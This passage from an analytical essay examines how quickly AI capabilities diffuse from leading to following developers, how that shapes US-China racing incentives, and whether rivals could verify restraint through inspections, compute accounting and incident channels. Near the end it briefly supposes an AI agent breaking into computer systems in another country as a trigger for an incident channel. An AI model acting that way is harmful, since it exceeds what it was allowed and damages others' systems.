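The available estimates of diffusion put followers months, not years, behind the leaders. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about four months. In July the UK's AI Security Institute put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months. Epoch had estimated in January that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. These estimates are not independent, because many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

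All these lags are much shorter than the two-year lead Aschenbrenner wanted. A six-month delay for safety would use up most or all of a lead of four to seven months.

The true gap could be larger than estimated, because the estimates mostly compare publicly available models. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration was higher than the 1.7 times figure the company had published with one of its models, and METR explained that it had included models not yet on sale. If a leader keeps its best model to itself for three months, a follower that seems to be four months behind is actually seven months behind, unless it is also holding models back.

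Tests can also make a follower look closer than it is. Matching the score of a leader's model on published problems is easier than matching that model's usefulness in research, especially for a developer that has trained its own model to do well on such problems. None of these estimates measures the most important lag for an arms race, which is in how much AI helps each country build the next system.

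### Ideas, weights and compute

Followers can catch up by obtaining ideas, model weights (the trained parameters) or compute. Each spreads at a different speed, so a lead could disappear in one and last in another.

Ideas are probably the easiest thing for a follower to obtain, because researchers publish them and take them to new jobs. Knowing which ideas work also saves compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent only about 10 percent of its research compute in 2024 on final training runs and the rest on experiments. If a project divided 100 units of compute the same way, a follower that could skip two-thirds of the experiments would need only 40.

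The same source gives a reason to doubt that copying is this easy. It cites estimates of similar ratios for Chinese companies, which are often described as followers. If these companies could simply take proven methods from American laboratories, they should need relatively few experiments. They may be copying less than people suppose, or copying may require many experiments.

A follower can get a leader's model weights immediately if the developer releases them, but otherwise has to steal them. A stolen model would let the follower match the leader for a time, but the follower could not learn from it how to train the next one. The follower would also need compute to use the model for research. Anthropic says that about 30,000 AI agents were working at once on its most-used internal platform in August. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding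 models had grown 100-fold in six months. A follower with too few chips to run the stolen model on a similar scale would do research much more slowly than the leader.

Compute spreads most slowly, because a country must make or buy chips, build data centres and power them, and export controls can hinder this. The world's AI computing capacity is doubling about every seven months, according to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, so a country that is behind must build quickly just to keep its share.

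Rendall and colleagues mention the view that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. That is plausible for an advantage in ideas or model weights, but not for one in data centres, which spies cannot steal.

A shortage of compute could by itself explain a lag of several months. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, while the compute used in training grows four- or fivefold. Together, these trends multiply a developer's effective compute by 12 to 15 each year. A follower with a quarter of the leader's compute would then be a little over six months behind, even if it learned all the leader's ideas immediately.

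A follower with less compute would be at a greater disadvantage if new ideas worked best at large scale, as some research cited by Cunningham and colleagues suggests. In the standard model, a follower with the leader's ideas and a quarter of its compute has a quarter of its capability. Cunningham and colleagues also describe an extreme version in which better algorithms help only a developer with enough compute to exploit them. The same follower could then have as little as a sixteenth of the leader's capability.

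### A constant lag can be a growing lead

A follower can stay exactly four months behind while the difference in capability grows. The leader is twice as capable if capability doubles every four months, and 16 times as capable if it doubles every month.

| Time for capability to double | Leader's advantage with a 4-month lag | Leader's advantage with a 7-month lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
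| 4 months | 2 times | 3.4 times |
| 2 months | 4 times | 11 times |
| 1 month | 16 times | 128 times |

China could therefore be only months behind and the United States could still have a decisive lead, because a few months can make a large difference in capability when progress is fast.

But these multiples depend on how one measures capability. Ord gives the example of chess ratings, which rise by a fixed amount whenever a player's odds of winning multiply by a fixed factor. The same progress looks steady in rating points and exponential in odds. A 16-fold advantage in odds is about 480 rating points, while a twofold advantage is about 120. Neither number measures how much more a country could do with its AI, so a 16-fold lead on some test does not mean 16 times the military or economic power.

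### How diffusion affects the incentive to race

Faster diffusion makes a lead less valuable. In the gap model, suppose a one-time effort gains the leader 10 points. If the gap shrinks by 5 percent a month, the total benefit equals that of holding the full 10 points for 20 months. If followers catch up at 30 percent a month instead of 15, the gap shrinks by 20 percent a month, and the benefit equals that of holding the full 10 points for only five months.

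But a leader determined to stay 10 points ahead has to work harder when diffusion is faster. It must gain an extra half a point a month in the first case and two points in the second. If each point costs $1 billion, the monthly cost rises from $500 million to $2 billion. A leader that values its position at $1 billion a month would pay the first amount but not the second. One that values it at $3 billion would pay either, so faster diffusion would make it spend four times as much. Faster diffusion therefore makes a leader that wants a modest advantage compete less, but it can make one that thinks it must not lose compete harder.

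The second leader also has a reason to guard its work, since security that brought the followers' rate back down to 15 percent would save it $1.5 billion a month. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts to METR's report partly on such grounds. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He was worried about safety as well as competition, but whatever the motive, secrecy protects the lead and keeps rivals from knowing how large it is.

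Cheap imitation makes being first less urgent for a follower, since falling behind is no longer permanent. It also lowers the cost of staying in the competition, so countries that would otherwise have given up may join. More competitors make restraint harder. If each rival independently has a 90 percent chance of holding back, a leader with one rival can be 90 percent confident that nobody will race, but a leader with five can be only 59 percent confident.

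According to The Next Web, Anthropic argued in June that one laboratory pausing alone would only change who leads. A follower four months behind would overtake a leader that paused for six months, provided the follower could keep up its pace. But a follower that had been advancing mainly by copying would slow down once there was nothing new to copy. The risk a leader takes by pausing therefore depends on how followers have been catching up, as well as on how far behind they are.

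### What data would settle the question?

Cunningham and colleagues list figures that AI companies could publish, including the compute used to train recent models, the division of research spending between people, experiments and running AI, and the share of technical advances that AI produces. There is no public data on how much laboratories spend on running AI for research. Companies could also give a better model to some teams and not others to test how much it raises productivity. Ord wants companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

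These figures would show how fast a leader is accelerating. To learn whether its lead is growing, analysts would need the same figures from followers, including Chinese companies, and regular tests of both sides' unreleased models. It would also help to know how long followers take to reproduce a new method, and whether they copy it or develop it through their own research.

A change in the leader's pace takes months to show up in lag estimates. Suppose a follower is four months behind when the leader speeds up to 1.9 times its old pace, while the follower keeps its own pace. For the next four months, the follower is still reaching levels that the leader reached before it accelerated, so the measured lag stays at four months. After a year it is nearly eight. Epoch's May 2026 estimate compared followers with what leaders could do around January, only a few months after the period that METR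 used as its baseline. If the lag is still about four months in late 2027, followers have probably accelerated too, but if it has doubled, the leaders are pulling away.

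## Can rivals see each other's progress and verify restraint?

Companies keep secret most of the figures that would show whether an AI lead is growing, so rival governments have to guess. Schelling feared that such guessing would speed up a missile race. Governments that wanted to slow AI down would also need a way to verify each other's restraint, because otherwise each would have a reason to keep building in case the other had not stopped.

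### What would inspectors learn?

Inspections can endanger the country that allows them. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman describe a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors who see enough to catch cheating may also learn things that would help their own side in a war.

Suppose we measure inspectors' access on a scale from 0 to 100. If they need 40 to catch cheating, and the inspected country can allow 60 before it reveals too much, any level from 40 to 60 will work. If they need 70 and the country can allow only 30, no level will work, even if both sides would be better off with an agreement.

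Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that AI is like the second case. They look at how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply the technology is built into a country's economy and armed forces.

| Technology | Can outsiders tell military from civilian uses? | Where it is used | What inspection involves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
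| Aircraft and ships | Usually | Widely | A distant look is often enough |
| Nuclear technology | With close inspection | At a few dedicated sites | Close inspection reveals little else |
| AI | Hardly at all | Almost everywhere | Close inspection reveals a great deal |

Vaynman and Volpe say AI falls in a "dead zone" for arms control. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can inspect a nuclear power station without learning much about a country's tanks or aircraft. But to check a general-purpose AI model, inspectors might need to see its algorithms, its training data and its owner's plans for using it. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an "IAEA for AI".

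They expect AI to make other weapons harder to inspect too. During the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, fighters quickly turned commercial drones into weapons. With AI, such conversions might take hours rather than months, because armies could retrain software instead of rebuilding equipment. A warship without a crew doesn't need cabins or life-support systems, so it could look like a cargo ship.

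Their argument applies best to agreements that restrict military AI and leave civilian AI alone, because inspectors then have to work out what each system is for. If an agreement limited every training run above a certain size, inspectors would not need to know what each run was for. American officials saw a similar advantage in a complete ban on missile defences. But a limit on all large training runs would deprive both countries of civilian benefits as well as weapons, so governments would be less willing to accept it.

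### A cartel of states and companies

Vaynman and Volpe want military AI to remain recognisable, so that rivals can see each other's build-ups and perhaps agree to limit particular weapons later. They do not propose limits on AI itself.

They cite rockets as a precedent. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space launchers in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put missiles in remote underground silos to protect them from attack, but they kept space launchers above ground and designed them to lift heavy loads. These changes let outsiders tell missiles from space launchers, though neither government made them to help inspectors.

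For AI, they propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would set common standards. Military systems might carry a cryptographic watermark, run on special chips, or explain their decisions in a form people could check. Members would require allies to follow the standards in return for military AI or security guarantees, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group requires safeguards from countries that buy civilian nuclear technology. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, such as access to government contracts and help with the cost of compliance.

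Vaynman and Volpe doubt that one country could impose such rules, since American chip controls have not stopped Chinese companies such as DeepSeek from building competitive models. They also think a deal between Washington and Beijing alone would leave out too many other states and companies.

A watermark would identify only the systems whose owners admitted that they were military. A government that wanted to cheat could leave it off and do the work in a civilian data centre. Special hardware would help more if military AI could not run well on ordinary chips, because a government could not quickly convert a civilian data centre. But governments would give up one of AI's main military attractions, the chance to use commercial advances almost immediately.

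The cartel would also leave companies free to race towards AGI. Vaynman and Volpe are less worried about this because they expect rivals to reach major milestones publicly and at about the same time. If a lead can grow, or if companies hide their best models, governments would still have a strong reason to build.

### What hardware reveals

In the same collection, Miles Brundage is more hopeful about verification because the most advanced AI depends on computing hardware, which is hard to hide. The supply of advanced chips depends largely on a few companies, including Nvidia in the United States, TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and ASML in the Netherlands. Large data centres also need a lot of construction and electricity. Governments can already roughly estimate how much compute their rivals have, and he thinks stricter reporting rules would improve those estimates.

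But knowing where the chips are is not enough. A company can rent a data centre in another country, which makes it harder to tell who controls the hardware. Outsiders also cannot tell from a building or its power use whether the chips are used for civilian or military work. And some estimates suggest that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds a year. At that rate, a data centre that looks unchanged could do three times as much after a year.

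Brundage suggests that inspectors could account for how a country uses most of its compute, since a chip can do only so many calculations a second. The rest is called "dark compute", and a secret project would have to run on it. Suppose a country has 1,000 units of compute a month and a breakout needs 1,200 in total. If inspectors can account for 900 units a month, the breakout would take twelve months on the remaining 100. If they can account for only 400, it would take two months.

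Efforts to slow a rival can also make that rival harder to monitor. Brundage warns that tracking will become more complicated if China makes more of its own chips. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because it was trying to build up its own supply. The H200 is the most advanced chip the United States lets China buy.

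In November 2026 the American government also tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including those in rented data centres abroad. The limits make it harder to do secret work in foreign data centres, but they give China more reason to develop chips whose sales the United States cannot track. Brundage thinks monitoring could still work as long as advanced chip factories remain so expensive that governments can easily spot them.

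A rival could also use a full list of data centres to choose targets for sabotage. Schelling saw the same drawback in letting inspectors count missiles.

### Verification methods in 2025 and 2026

Nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives an example from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads.

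Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable test that could show an AI system is dangerous before it does harm. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside neural networks, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

Checking that a country has kept to a limit on compute should be easier than proving that a system is safe. In 2025 Brundage described research on hardware that could confirm certain facts about an AI system without revealing everything else about it. The hardware might show, for example, that a model had stayed the same in some respect, or that its owner had not broken an agreed rule. Inspectors would combine this with software checks, as nuclear inspectors combine visits with satellite images and monitors at the gates. He thought such methods could work for the most advanced systems but not for the huge number of smaller ones.

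Verification methods were not ready for a treaty. Brundage wanted much faster research and noted that earlier arms control agreements had taken years to develop. In 2026 Fujimoto and Benz still judged that neither diplomacy nor technical verification was ready for military AI. They suggested that it might be too early for AI arms control because countries were still deciding how to use the technology.

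Until then, governments can take confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation rather than limits. Brundage's examples include joint safety research, visits to each other's laboratories and advance notice of major new models. These might persuade a government not to assume the worst about its rival, but they would not show that the rival had stopped building.

### Catching a breakout in time

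Restraint is safe if a state can detect a rival's breakout and respond before it succeeds. Suppose detection takes one month and the response takes two. The state can then respond in time to a breakout that takes twelve months. If the breakout takes only two months, inspectors would still discover it halfway through, but the response would come a month too late.

Faster AI research can turn the first case into the second even if the inspectors are just as effective. A breakout that needs twelve months of research at today's pace would take two months at six times that pace. The three-month system fails once research is more than four times as fast as it is today.

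A state might also use AI to respond faster. If the two-month response consisted entirely of research, it would take about ten days at six times the normal pace. Detection and response together would then take about 40 days, less than the two-month breakout. The system would fail only if research was more than ten times as fast as normal. But a response that required building data centres or persuading allies to impose sanctions would not speed up in the same way.

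Inspectors can also miss a secret project. Suppose they visit once a month, and each visit has an independent 50 percent chance of finding it. If a response takes two months, only visits made at least two months before the breakout succeeds leave enough time to respond.

| Length of breakout | Useful visits | Chance that all of them miss it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 10 | 0.1% |
| 6 months | 4 | 6% |
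| 4 months | 2 | 25% |
| 2 months | 0 | 100% |

Dark compute becomes a bigger problem over time. In the earlier example, a breakout needed 1,200 units of compute, so a country with 400 dark units a month could complete it in three months, just as the response arrived. Suppose the compute needed falls by two-thirds each year, while the country's total compute doubles every seven months, the estimated global rate.

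| | Now | After one year | After two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute needed for a breakout | 1,200 | 400 | 133 |
| Country's compute per month | 1,000 | 3,300 | 10,800 |
| Dark compute that allows a three-month breakout | 400 | 133 | 44 |
| Share that inspectors must account for | 60% | 96% | 99.6% |

If an agreement also froze the country's compute at 1,000 units a month, inspectors would have to account for 87 percent of it after one year and 96 percent after two. The freeze would make verification easier, but verification would still get harder over time because algorithms would keep improving. This assumes that the danger comes from reaching a fixed level of capability. If a cheater also had to overtake a rival that was still advancing, it would need more compute.

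A faster response could make up for slower detection. Brundage suggests chips that could be switched off remotely if inspectors confirmed a violation. If the shutdown took only a few days, a state that needed a month to detect a two-month breakout could still stop it. But few governments would let a rival hold an off-switch for much of their economy, and the shutdown would not work on chips made without the switch.

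If states cannot detect cheating and respond in time, each has a reason to keep chips and research teams ready as a precaution. Its rival could easily mistake this for preparation for a breakout.

### Would a faster race be clearer?

Sarah Kreps thinks a faster and more open race might be safer. She compares the time before AGI with 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union understood little about each other's intentions and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She thinks rivals would be less likely to miscalculate if they could follow each other's progress through published test results and the amount of compute each was using. She does not expect them to reveal their full designs.

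She also thinks AGI could help leaders predict how a rival would react to, say, a blockade or economic sanctions. Countries would run their own simulations but agree on some common methods and assumptions, so that they would expect similar consequences.

The early Cold War is weak evidence that relations became safer because the two sides understood each other better. By the time the worst crises had passed, both sides were also acquiring forces that could survive a first strike, which gave them less reason to attack in any case.

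Brundage thinks speed makes crises more likely. One danger is a "flash war", in which automated military systems react to each other so quickly that people cannot stop the fighting before it spreads. A government might also attack because it believes a rival is about to gain an overwhelming advantage. During the Cold War, leaders had years to develop hotlines and ideas about deterrence, but he thinks AI could change the balance of power within weeks or months.

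Brundage also sees signs that competition is already making companies less careful. Companies used to hold some new models back for many months, but by 2025 outside testing usually lasted only days or weeks. Better testing methods might explain some of the change, but he points out that companies were still releasing models with flaws they knew about or could easily have found.

The two also expect AGI at very different times. Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If Brundage is right, there will not be the long period of uncertainty that worries Kreps, but her timeline would give governments more time to develop verification before the fastest changes.

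But seeing a rival's progress cannot make every race safe. If a government needs two months to respond and its rival can break out in less, it will respond too late even if it detects the breakout on the first day. Kreps's argument is stronger when progress is slow enough for governments to act on what they see.

Kreps also admits that a country could put itself at a disadvantage by revealing its progress while its rival stayed silent, and that China might prefer secrecy. She suggests small steps that each side can check, so that neither has to reveal everything at once. But Armstrong and colleagues found that developers who know too much about each other's positions may take fewer precautions.

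### What companies and governments have tried

Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing independent evaluators inside companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

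METR's staff saw far more at Anthropic than outsiders could, but the company cut much of their best evidence before publication. This trade-off between transparency and security would be much harder to manage if the evaluators came from China. An independent group could in principle see everything and publish only its conclusion, but the US and Chinese governments would both have to trust it.

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that month to hold talks on AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the next meeting would take place by November. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that China's foreign ministry also announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

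In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China analyst Paul Triolo explains that such a channel would first require both governments to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then to agree on which ones to tell each other about. One likely trigger for using the channel would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in the other country. Chris McGuire, a former US national security official, thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the two governments could achieve. He said China was behind but close enough to believe it could catch up.

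On 10 November Bessent said the two sides also expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the Trump–Xi summit in Shenzhen the following week would move the dialogue forward.

After the two presidents met on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He also said that AI should not be allowed to carry out major military actions by itself. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government had explained how anyone would check compliance. They also hadn't settled which military actions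 counted as major or how closely a person had to be involved.

China's account of the summit promised more cooperation on AI and a plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. This fits the broad Chinese use of "strategic stability". AsiaOne's report on the summit does not mention a separate round of AI talks between officials.

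None of these steps has yet done much to reduce either country's incentive to build AI. The agreement on human control covers how states use AI, not how much they develop. It would also be hard to verify, since an army could claim that an officer had approved an attack even if a machine had made the real decision. The incident channel might help crisis stability by stopping one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not show either side how far ahead the other was.

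The competition for chips also continued. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) described the new American restrictions as a threat to improved relations, and The Straits Times reported that China had threatened countermeasures. Bessent said after the summit that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead.

Comparing testing methods could eventually do more to weaken the incentive to build. If the two governments used the same tests and shared the results, each would have a better idea of what the other's AI could do and less reason to plan for the worst. But the tests would have to include unreleased models, which each side has the most reason to hide.
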